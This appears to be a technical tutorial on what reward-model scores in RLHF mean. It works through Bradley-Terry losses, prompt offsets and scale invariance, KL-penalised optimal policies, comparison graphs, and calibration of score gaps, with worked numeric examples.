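# What the Scores of a Reward Model Do and Do Not Mean

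## Where a reward score comes from

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number representing how much people would like that response. Developers train reward models on records of people's choices and then use the scores to train chat assistants, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Outside training, people also print the scores beside a model's answers, or use them to colour the words of an answer, and offer the result as evidence about what a system rewards.

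Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. An assistant replies, "Check with a pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure," and a reward model gives this reply a score of −3.2. Because of how developers build and train reward models, the score has a fairly exact meaning only when compared with the score of another reply to the same question. On its own it means next to nothing, so the minus sign does not indicate disapproval and the 3.2 does not indicate how much.

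### From a language model to one number

A reward model is usually built from a language model, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the text so far, the language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to work with, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 has probability 0.04, and its log-probability is ln 0.5 + ln 0.1 + ln 0.8, or about −3.2.

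A log-probability of −3.2 always means that the model would produce that exact reply about one time in 25. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so the minus sign is not a judgement of the reply. A reward score of −3.2 looks the same but is a different kind of quantity.

A language model computes a hidden state for each token, a long list of numbers that encodes the text up to that point. Its final layer ordinarily turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a "head" that outputs a single number, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state (plus, sometimes, a constant). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took a model they had already trained to write summaries and added a head with random starting weights. In *Training language models to follow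 instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did much the same with a version of GPT-3 while developing InstructGPT, an early instruction-following assistant from OpenAI.

These networks process text from left to right, so each token's hidden state reflects that token and the ones before it, and only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole response. The standard code in Lambert's *Reward Modeling* therefore applies the head at the last real token, which is often a special token that marks the end of the text. Developers can apply the same head at earlier tokens, but the usual training gives those outputs no target. Lambert contrasts this design with outcome reward models, which developers train at every token to predict whether the final answer will be correct.

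### What the labelers record

The training data consist of comparisons. Labelers see two or more responses to one prompt and mark which they prefer. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, so this method produces many comparisons with little labeling, but the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

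The labeler doesn't have to be a person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes many popular datasets in which a strong language model is the judge. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Some reward models learn from absolute ratings, but the common kind learns only from pairs.

What "better" means depends on the instructions labelers receive, so two reward models can learn from quite different questions. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveyed the post to someone who would never read it. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training when it conflicted with other aims, such as avoiding harm. They reversed that priority for the final evaluation.

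Each comparison also records little. Labelers sometimes mark how strongly they prefer a response, for instance on an eight-point scale, but before training, developers commonly keep only which response was "chosen" and which was "rejected". A chosen response is only better than the alternative in the labeler's judgment, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong, or both right. The label also leaves out the labeler's reason. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, describes a medical question where the labeler prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the labeler valued caution relative to brevity, so the reward model has to infer some trade-off from many such choices.

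The choices are noisy, too. The labelers who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a score summarises choices on which careful people often differ. In a test that split the labelers into five groups, reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on and 70% accurate for a held-out group. The small drop suggests that the models had learned more than the quirks of particular people.

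### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption that links the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every item has a positive strength p, and that item A beats item B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), and dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives

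P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which equals one half when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other. Equivalently, A's score minus the other score is the logarithm of the odds that a labeler picks A.

Training looks for network weights that make the recorded choices probable. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to shrink, is

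loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose a second reply to the ibuprofen question, "Yes, that is fine," scores −4.7. The pharmacist reply scored −3.2, so the gap is −3.2 − (−4.7) = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. The reward model therefore predicts that a labeler would choose the pharmacist reply about 82% of the time, or at odds of roughly 4.5 to 1. If the labeler chooses it, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the labeler chooses the other reply, the loss is −ln 0.18, or about 1.70.

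The gradient of the loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down with equal strength. That strength is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the recorded choice, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore has almost no effect on training.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 96.8 and 95.3 would have produced the same loss as −3.2 and −4.7, so the comparison does not determine whether a score is negative. Developers often choose the zero point by convention, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they shifted all the scores so that their labelers' own demonstration answers averaged zero.

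The formula is a rough assumption about people. It reduces everything a labeler cares about to one scale. Zhao defends it on the modest grounds that it yields a simple loss. Real labels also reflect fatigue, expertise and disagreement about values. The 82% is a prediction under that assumption, and its accuracy should be checked on each kind of text.

### How developers use the scores

The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, in which developers generate several responses to a prompt, score them all and show the user the one with the highest score. Developers also filter training data this way. They sample many responses to many prompts, keep those with high scores and train the language model to imitate them. The result depends on the filtering rule, as Lambert shows with an example of five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response to each prompt retains one from every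 prompt, while keeping the five highest scores overall retains two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. The second rule compares scores across prompts, which no labeler ever did. The third use is reinforcement learning, in which a language model, now called the policy, writes responses, receives their scores as reward and is trained to increase that reward. Without a constraint, the policy can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers penalize it for moving away from the reference model, the language model it started from. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

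### The policy that a reward implies

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which ties reward scores to log-probabilities. Write x for the prompt, y for a response, π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise the average, over responses drawn from π, of

r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of moving away. (Some papers use the letter β for the reciprocal.) The best possible policy is

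π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses, and makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy, in other words, is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

The proof takes a few lines, and Lambert spells out every step. Taking logarithms of the formula for π_r and solving for the reward gives

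r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π_r. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the optimum.

In a simplified example, the two replies about ibuprofen are the only ones possible, the reference model gives the blunt one 80% of the time, and β = 1.

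| Reply | Score r | π_ref | π_r | log(π_r / π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Check with a pharmacist first…" | −3.2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | +0.97 |
| "Yes, that is fine." | −4.7 | 0.80 | 0.47 | −0.53 |

With β = 1, training raises the probability of the pharmacist reply from 20% to 53%. With β = 0.5 it would reach 83%, and with β = 10 only about 23%. The blunt reply scores lower but still has a 47% probability at β = 1 because it was so much more likely under the reference model. How often a trained model gives a reply therefore depends on the reference model as well as on the reward.

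The last column of the table applies the equation for r. Adding β log Z(x), which is −4.17 here, to +0.97 and −0.53 gives the original scores of −3.2 and −4.7. The replies differ by 1.5 in both columns, but the pharmacist reply's value is negative in one and positive in the other.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reversed this argument. For any two language models π and π_ref, where π_ref gives some probability to everything π can write, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) is a reward function whose optimal policy is π. They call it the implicit reward. Any other reward with the same optimal policy differs from it only by β log Z(x), a term that depends on the prompt but not the response. Nobody can compute this term for a real model, since it sums over every possible text, but it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. This let the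 researchers put the implicit reward directly into the Bradley-Terry loss and train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

The implicit reward needs more careful interpretation for models trained in another way. Reinforcement learning reaches the optimum only approximately, so the log ratio between a finished assistant and its starting point describes a reward that would explain the assistant's behaviour, which may differ from the one its developers used. Developers also often do not publish β, and without it the log ratio gives the implicit reward only up to a scaling factor.

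### A number per response, a colour per token

Reward scores usually appear in one of two displays. The first shows a score beside each response, like the −3.2 beside the advice to see a pharmacist, sometimes in a table that covers many prompts or several reward models. The second is a token map, or reward heatmap, which shades each token of the response according to a number, typically with one colour for values below zero and another for values above. These numbers may come from applying a reward model's head at every token, or from subtracting one language model's log-probability for each token from another's. Maps made in these two ways can look identical, but they have to be interpreted differently.

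Both displays invite misreadings. The ones that later sections take apart are made-up illustrations, except where a named source supplies the case.

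## Finding which features of a score the training data fixed

We can test whether comparisons fix a feature of a reward score by changing the feature and recomputing the probability of every recorded choice. If no probability changes, the old and new scores fit the data equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind could never distinguish them. Such a change to the scores is an invariance of the data. The data identify a feature only if no invariance can alter it. Reward scores are partially identified, since comparisons determine the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt but not their overall level.

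### Adding a constant under one prompt

Let r be any reward function, let f be any function of the prompt alone, and define

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x).

For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt x,

r′(x,y₁) − r′(x,y₂) = r(x,y₁) + f(x) − r(x,y₂) − f(x) = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂).

The Bradley-Terry probability depends on the scores only through this difference, so every comparison is equally probable under r and r′. The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of those probabilities, so it is also the same. The number f(x) is the prompt offset. It can be any number, such as +4 for one prompt and −1,000 for the next, and it need not be related to the prompt's content.

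Ranking more than two responses doesn't fix the offset f(x) either. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for the Plackett-Luce model, in which the labeler picks the best of K responses, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of each pick is exp(r) for the picked response, divided by the sum of exp(r) over all the responses still available. Adding f(x) to every score multiplies the top and bottom of that fraction by exp(f(x)), which cancels. The rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected therefore leave the offset undetermined, as single pairs do.

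If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data cover every pair of responses to a prompt, the data fix the scores for that prompt up to a constant offset. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so if two reward functions r and r′ give the same preference probabilities, they also give the same score gap between any two responses to a prompt x. The difference r′ − r is therefore the same for every response to x and depends only on x.

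### Multiplying every score

Comparisons fix reward scores up to a shift. People often say the scores can also be stretched, but multiplying every score by a positive number c changes the probability from σ(gap) to σ(c × gap), unless c is 1 or the gap is zero. Stretching preserves rankings, because c × gap has the same sign as the gap, but it changes the likelihood.

Suppose 73 of 100 labelers prefer one response to another, and the reward model puts a gap of 1.0 between them. The average loss is 0.583. Doubling the scores raises the average loss to 0.667 and makes the 100 recorded choices about 4,300 times less probable. The 27 choices for the other response rule out the larger gap. A gap of one unit always means odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

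The mistaken claim probably comes from settings where it is true. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what several kinds of data can and cannot fix. If labelers always picked the option with the higher reward, their choices would reveal only the order of the rewards, and any change that preserved that order would fit the choices equally well. Choices between gambles still allow adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive constant, which is the classic result about utilities in economics. Noisy choices contain more information than perfect ones, because the rate of disagreement shows how far apart two options are.

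That information depends on an assumption about the noise. A more general form of the model divides the gap by a "temperature", with higher temperatures making choices more random. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, set the temperature to 1 because scaling the reward has the same effect as changing the temperature. The unit of score is therefore a convention, which everyone who uses the plain Bradley-Terry formula has already adopted. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that drop this convention and learn a mean and a standard deviation for each response. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every preference probability unchanged, so comparisons no longer fix the scale for these models.

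Real datasets also constrain the scale less than the mathematics suggests, because the mathematics assumes that many labelers judge each pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that the usual dataset compares each response only once. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These two choices don't show which preference is stronger. A reward model has to infer strength from how its predictions generalize across similar comparisons, and it may do this badly.

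### Four scores, shifted and doubled

In this example, two responses to prompt A score 1.2 and 0.2, and two responses to prompt B score −3.0 and −5.0. Each probability below is the chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring of a prompt's two responses.

| | Prompt A | Probability | Prompt B | Probability | All four, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1.2, 0.2 | 0.73 | −3.0, −5.0 | 0.88 | A1, A2, B1, B2 |
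| 4 added under B | 1.2, 0.2 | 0.73 | 1.0, −1.0 | 0.88 | A1, B1, A2, B2 |
| Every score doubled | 2.4, 0.4 | 0.88 | −6.0, −10.0 | 0.98 | A1, A2, B1, B2 |

If we add 4 to both scores under B, the new scores fit the same comparisons exactly as well, but the better answer to B now has a positive score and beats the worse answer to A. Someone who saw only the original scores might conclude that the model treats both answers to B as bad and as worse than either answer to A, but that conclusion depends entirely on the offset.

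Doubling the scores preserves every sign and the order of all four responses, but it changes the predicted share of labelers who would choose one answer over another. The original scores imply that 73% of labelers would choose the better answer to A, while the doubled scores imply 88%. A few dozen new labels could show which figure is closer.

### What each use of the scores needs

An unidentified feature does harm only when someone relies on it. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by describing both the data source and the use as functions. The data source takes a reward function and returns data (with unlimited comparisons, a complete list of preference probabilities). The use takes a reward function and returns a result, such as a chosen response or a trained policy. The data are sufficient for that use if any two reward functions that produce the same data also produce the same result.

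| Use | Changes that leave the result alone | Reason | Are comparisons within prompts enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n choice | Any increasing transformation, which can differ from prompt to prompt | Only the position of the highest score matters | Yes |
| Training with a KL penalty | Any prompt offset; stretching by c if β also grows by c | The offset cancels, and the policy depends on r/β | Yes, once β is set |
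| One fixed cut-off for all prompts | No offset, and no stretching unless the cut-off is 0 | A shift can carry a response across the line | No |
| Mean over several reward models, to rank responses to one prompt | A separate offset for each model and prompt; one stretch shared by all models | The offsets average into a single prompt offset, but unequal stretches reweight the models | Yes |
| Minimum over several reward models, to rank responses to one prompt | Only increasing transformations shared by all the models | A separate offset can change which model supplies the minimum | No |
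| Average gain of one policy over another on the same prompts | Any prompt offset; stretching changes the size of the gain but not its sign | Both averages contain the same offset | Yes |

Best-of-n sampling tolerates the most change in the scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to get the order right to pick good outputs, and they propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response wins its comparison, then using the classifier's output as the score. The argument does not extend to training with a KL penalty, where the differences between scores also matter. Suppose two replies are equally likely under the reference model, their scores are 1 and 2, and β is 1. The optimal policy gives the better reply 73% of the time. Cubing the scores to 1 and 8 keeps the order but raises the figure to 99.9%.

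In KL-penalised training, the offset does not affect the optimal policy. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies exp(r(x,y)/β) by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β), for every response, and dividing by Z(x) removes that factor. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) applies the same argument to training that encourages varied output without a reference model. Scale does affect the policy, but only through the ratio r/β, so doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β.

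These results describe the optimum, which actual training does not reach. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) notes that subtracting a baseline from the reward keeps the order of responses but can change how noisy the training updates are. For this reason, developers often rescale each batch of rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A gap between rescaled scores is no longer the logarithm of the odds, so it matters whether scores taken from a training log were rescaled.

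Almost any change to the scores can change which responses pass a global cut-off. Global cut-offs include rules such as "flag every response below zero" and the filtering rule that keeps the highest scores across all prompts, where the lowest kept score sets the cut-off. In the example with prompts A and B, a cut-off at zero rejects both answers to B before the shift and keeps one afterwards.

Developers combine several reward models in the hope that the errors of one will not be shared by the rest. A cautious way to combine the scores is to take the minimum, but this can make the result depend on an arbitrary offset. If one model scores two replies 2 and 1, and another scores them 0 and 3, the minima are 0 and 1, so the second reply wins. Adding an offset of 5 to both of the second model's scores is a change that no comparison can detect, yet the minima become 2 and 1, so the first reply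 wins. The mean favours the second reply by one point in both cases. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum and median are meaningless when the models have different offsets, and they changed their training objective to deal with this.

Adding an offset f(x) to the scores doesn't change the average gain of one policy over another, provided both policies answer the same prompts. Each policy's probabilities sum to one under every prompt, so f(x) adds the same amount to both averages. If the policies answer different prompts, the gain also includes any difference between their average offsets. A change to the scores that preserves the order of responses can still reverse which policy has the higher average. For example, a policy that always scores 1.0 beats one that scores 0 half the time and 1.8 the other half, by 1.0 to 0.9 on average. Cubing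 the scores preserves their order, but the first policy then loses by 1.0 to 2.9.

Using scores to learn what a model favours can require more of them than using them for training. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw this distinction for methods that infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Whether the inferred goals are the real ones matters a great deal for understanding the agent, but not much for imitating it. A set of scores can therefore work well for training an assistant and still be poor evidence for a statement about levels.

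### Potential shaping

The theory of Skalse and colleagues covers tasks with many steps. At each step an agent in state s takes an action a, arrives in a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s,a,s′). The return is a weighted sum of these rewards, where each step's weight is γ times the weight of the step before. Writing text fits if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

Potential shaping changes the rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state, with Φ = 0 for states where the task has ended, and set

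R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In a task that goes from s₀ to s₁ and then ends, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return, and the second adds γ × (0 − Φ(s₁)). The Φ(s₁) terms cancel, leaving −Φ(s₀). The same cancellation happens over any number of steps, so the change in the return depends only on where the agent started.

A prompt offset is potential shaping with a single step. If the agent writes the whole response in one action, the starting state is the prompt and the next state is the end, so the formula becomes r′(x,y) = r(x,y) − Φ(x). With more steps, shaping can also move reward from one token to another, which matters for token maps. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which uses these invariances to define a distance between reward functions, gives a converse. For any additive change that is not potential shaping, there is some reward and some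 environment in which none of the original optimal policies remain optimal after the change.

Unlike an offset, a constant added at every step changes the gap between answers of different lengths. Adding 0.01 per token gives a 50-token answer 0.5 more and a 300-token answer 3.0 more, which moves the gap between them by 2.5. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) makes the general point for reinforcement learning that shifting the reward changes the optimal policy when tasks truly end. The data may not reveal such a shift. In robotics and games, researchers often have people compare clips of equal length, so the added constants cancel. Knox and colleagues prove that when tasks vary in length, comparisons based on summed reward can fail to identify a reward function with the right optimal behaviour. Reward models for chat mostly avoid this problem, since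 labelers compare whole responses of different lengths.

Which features of the reward stay undetermined depends on which comparisons people make. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited noisy comparisons between complete trajectories (full runs of the task) fix the reward up to potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, except on steps that can never occur. The returns are then fixed up to a single shared constant, because the comparisons include trajectories that start in different states. When labelers compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own undetermined constant. If people can also compare fragments of behaviour with an empty fragment, even the shared constant is fixed, because an empty fragment has a return of zero by definition.

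All of this assumes unlimited data, labelers whose errors follow the assumed formula exactly, and a task that stays the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learned reward can be almost arbitrary in a new environment where actions have different consequences, at least when the reward depends on the state an action leads to.

### Comparisons have to connect

The comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each response and a line between any two that labelers compared. If a path of lines joins two dots, adding up the score gaps along the path gives the gap between them, even if nobody compared them directly. If the graph is in separate pieces, a different constant can be added to the scores in each piece without changing the gaps within it. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) states that no amount of data can settle the ranking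 of two items in different pieces.

Comparisons within prompts produce one or more pieces per prompt. If labelers compared response 1 only with response 2, and response 3 only with response 4, the data don't fix the gap between the scores of 1 and 3, even though all four responses answer the same prompt.

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat scores by analogy as voltages and comparisons as wires. Currents depend only on differences in voltage, so raising every voltage by the same amount leaves the currents unchanged, and if no wire joins two circuits, the currents give no information about the voltage between them. The error in an estimated gap between two items' scores depends on the electrical resistance between the items, which falls as people add comparisons and rises with the length of the path. If every link has the same number of comparisons,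 a chain of four links has four times the resistance of a direct link. The main term in their error bound grows with the square root of resistance, so the chain's error is about twice as large.

A connected set of comparisons does not guarantee finite scores. If one response wins all its comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as its score grows, so its best-fitting score is infinite. Bong and Rinaldo give the exact condition for finite scores, which dates from 1957. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. A pair with a single comparison always fails this condition.

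This is rarely a problem for chatbot leaderboards. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only about one comparison on average. If every response had its own independent score, the gaps between scores would all grow without limit during training. They stay finite because one network scores every response, so what it learns from one pair limits how it can score others, and because developers stop training before the gaps grow too large.

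Even a well-connected dataset fixes the gaps between scores only if the Bradley-Terry model is right. Suppose labelers choose A over B, B over C, and A over C, each 90% of the time. The first two preferences each require a gap of 2.2, so the model predicts a gap of 4.4 between A and C and a preference of nearly 99%. No set of scores reproduces all three preferences. If the dataset contains only A–B and B–C pairs, the fitted gap between A and C is 4.4, and it moves towards 2.2 as the share of A–C pairs grows. More generally, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever real preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry form, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses the developers sampled.

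### Where a network's actual offset comes from

A trained reward model always returns the same score for the same text, and it puts the responses to each prompt at a definite level. That level comes from the network's starting weights, any extra terms in the training objective, and the way the network generalises, not from the comparisons in the training data.

In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) write the output layer's weighted sum as w·h + b, with hidden state h, weights w and constant b. The difference between two responses' scores is w·(h_chosen − h_rejected), so b cancels and the gradient of the loss with respect to b is zero. The weights w change only along the difference between the two hidden states.

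In a toy network, the hidden state for each response contains two numbers. The first encodes the topic and equals 5 for both responses to a prompt. The second is 1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. Training on this pair adjusts only the second weight. If that weight reaches 0.5 and b is zero, the gap between the scores is 1.0 whatever the first weight is. With a first weight of 0.3 the scores are 2.0 and 1.0, and with a first weight of −0.3 they are −1.0 and −2.0. Both networks predict the same choice probabilities, but their scores have opposite signs because their first weights started at different random values.

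In a real network, other pairs do change the first weight, and training also alters the layers that produce the hidden states. The levels therefore drift during training, but this is a side effect of fitting the gaps, and no comparison corrects a level for being too high or too low.

Some developers choose the offset deliberately. Statisticians have to do this when they fit the Bradley-Terry model, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) treats such constraints as a family of choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "reward centering", or subtracting a running mean, among the standard adjustments to reward models. Subtracting one number from all the scores shifts the overall zero but doesn't change the differences between prompts.

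Eisenstein and colleagues go further and set the level of the scores under each prompt. They add a small penalty on the square of r_chosen + r_rejected, which is smallest when the two scores are equally far above and below zero. If the gap between the scores is 1 under prompt A and 2 under prompt B, a flexible enough network would score the responses to A at 0.5 and −0.5, and those to B at 1.0 and −1.0. The better response to B then scores higher than both responses to A only because the gap under B is wider. Zero is now the midpoint between the scores of the two responses that the dataset happened to contain, but that is all it means, so one of them gets a positive score even if both are terrible.

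The objection is strongest when it appeals to generalisation. A single network scores every prompt, and it may have learned from thousands of pairs that insults lower the score. If some prompt draws only insulting replies, the network will probably score all of them low, and those low scores then reflect something people care about. This is a reasonable guess, but it could be wrong without affecting the training loss, because a second network with different offsets for each prompt would fit the comparisons just as well.

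Reward models trained on the same data can differ in how they score new responses. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size, varying only the random seeds, and the models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant, models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 new responses was best. Ordinary training comparisons give some evidence about such choices, because they compare responses to the same prompt, but they give no direct evidence about how score levels should differ between prompts. That evidence has to come from ratings, labels, or comparisons between responses to different prompts.

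## Reading the gap between two responses to the same prompt

Anyone with new labeled comparisons can test whether the score gap between two responses to the same prompt correctly predicts labelers' choices. The prediction often needs correcting because the size of the gap also depends on how developers trained the model and when they stopped training.

### From a gap to a probability

For four gaps, the table gives the odds, exp(gap) to 1, and the predicted share of labelers who would choose the higher-scoring response, σ(gap). The last column applies a correction that the next part explains.

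| Gap | Odds | Predicted share | Share after correction (T = 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% | 57% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 91% |

Each extra unit of gap adds less than the one before to the predicted share of choices that go to the higher-scoring response. Going from a gap of 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, and going from 4 to 5 adds about one. To tell a gap of 4 from a gap of 6, someone would have to count how often people choose the lower-scoring response, which is about 18 times in every 1,000 choices at a gap of 4 and two or three times at a gap of 6.

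The conversion assumes that developers used the plain Bradley-Terry loss. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) also tried a hinge loss, which stops pushing two scores apart once the gap reaches a set margin. With that loss, the gap is no longer the logarithm of the odds. They also tried a loss that divides the gap by the combined size of the two scores. Doubling every score then leaves the loss unchanged, so the raw gap has no fixed unit.

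The result is also only the probability that a response is preferred to one particular alternative. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single reward score is not the probability that a response is correct, and that uses such as safety gating need an added calibration step. For that step, developers need correctness or safety labels rather than more preference pairs.

### Testing the conversion on held-out pairs

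The test needs comparisons whose prompts did not appear in the training data. For each pair, compute σ(gap), the predicted chance that a labeler chose the higher-scoring response. Sort the pairs into bins by this prediction, and count how often labelers chose that response in each bin. Plotting the observed shares against the predicted ones gives a calibration curve, which is a diagonal line if the predictions are right. Here is a made-up test with 1,000 pairs.

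| Mean prediction | Pairs | Observed share | Prediction with T = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 300 | 53% | 53% |
| 65% | 200 | 59% | 59% |
| 75% | 200 | 66% | 66% |
| 85% | 150 | 74% | 74% |
| 95% | 150 | 84% | 85% |

This reward model ranks the right response first more often than not, but it is overconfident. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) computes it as the average absolute difference between prediction and observation across bins, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. In the example it is about 7 percentage points. Some of that could be chance, since a bin of 150 pairs has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, but all five bins err in the same direction.

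The order of each pair matters in the code for this. Preference files often list the winner in a fixed place, as the data in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) do. A program that counts how often the response in that place won will get 100% in every bin. Counting how often the higher-scoring response won avoids the problem. The curve then starts at 50%, but no information is lost, because a 30% chance for one response is a 70% chance for the other.

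The simplest correction is to fit the temperature T, which the plain formula sets to 1:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_A − r_B) / T).

The best T gives the lowest average loss on the held-out pairs. A value above 1 means the raw gaps were too wide. In the example, T is about 1.7, which brings every bin to within a point of the observed share. Accuracy stays the same because rescaling preserves rankings.

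A correction looks better than it is when tested on the pairs used to fit it, so a fair test needs different pairs. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures on 11,026 pairs and tested them on 11,535 others with different prompts. Their ordinary Bradley-Terry models reached an accuracy of 73.6% and an average loss of 0.514. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.693. Always giving the higher-scoring response a 73.6% chance of being preferred would give about 0.577. The models' loss was lower than both, so the sizes of the gaps, as well as their signs, carried information about labelers' choices.

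A single temperature can only stretch or squeeze the curve. If a model is overconfident at small gaps and underconfident at large ones, isotonic regression may work better. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes it for process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. The method fits a step function that never decreases, so that the average prediction at each level matches the observed rate. It assumes nothing else about the curve's shape, but with few pairs it will fit noise.

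Averages can hide errors that cancel. Suppose a model predicts 80% for a group of coding pairs and a group of medical pairs, and the observed shares are 70% and 90%. The pooled curve looks perfect, yet both predictions are off by ten points. Thies and colleagues distinguish stronger and weaker forms of calibration for this kind of reason, and someone who plans to use a model on one kind of text needs a separate curve for it. They also prove that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on picking the best of several responses, or the reverse. When they tested reward models on RewardBench 2, which requires picking the best of four responses, the better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The match was imperfect, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, so a high leaderboard rank can't replace a calibration test.

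### Why gaps grow during training

If 90% of labelers prefer one response to another, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. At 99%, the best gap is 4.6. At 100%, there is no best gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8.

Most datasets are close to this extreme. A pair with a single label looks unanimous, even if a hundred labelers would have split 60 to 40. A strong language model used as a judge may in fact choose the same response nearly every time. Using one network to score all the pairs keeps the gaps smaller, but this effect weakens as training repeats the same pairs. The final scale therefore depends on the number of passes through the data, the learning rate and any penalty on large scores.

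Developers usually decide when to stop training based on accuracy, which ignores the size of the gaps. The stopping point with the best accuracy may also depend on the test set. Kaufmann and colleagues found that two passes through their data worked better on held-out pairs from the same dataset, while three worked better on RewardBench 2.

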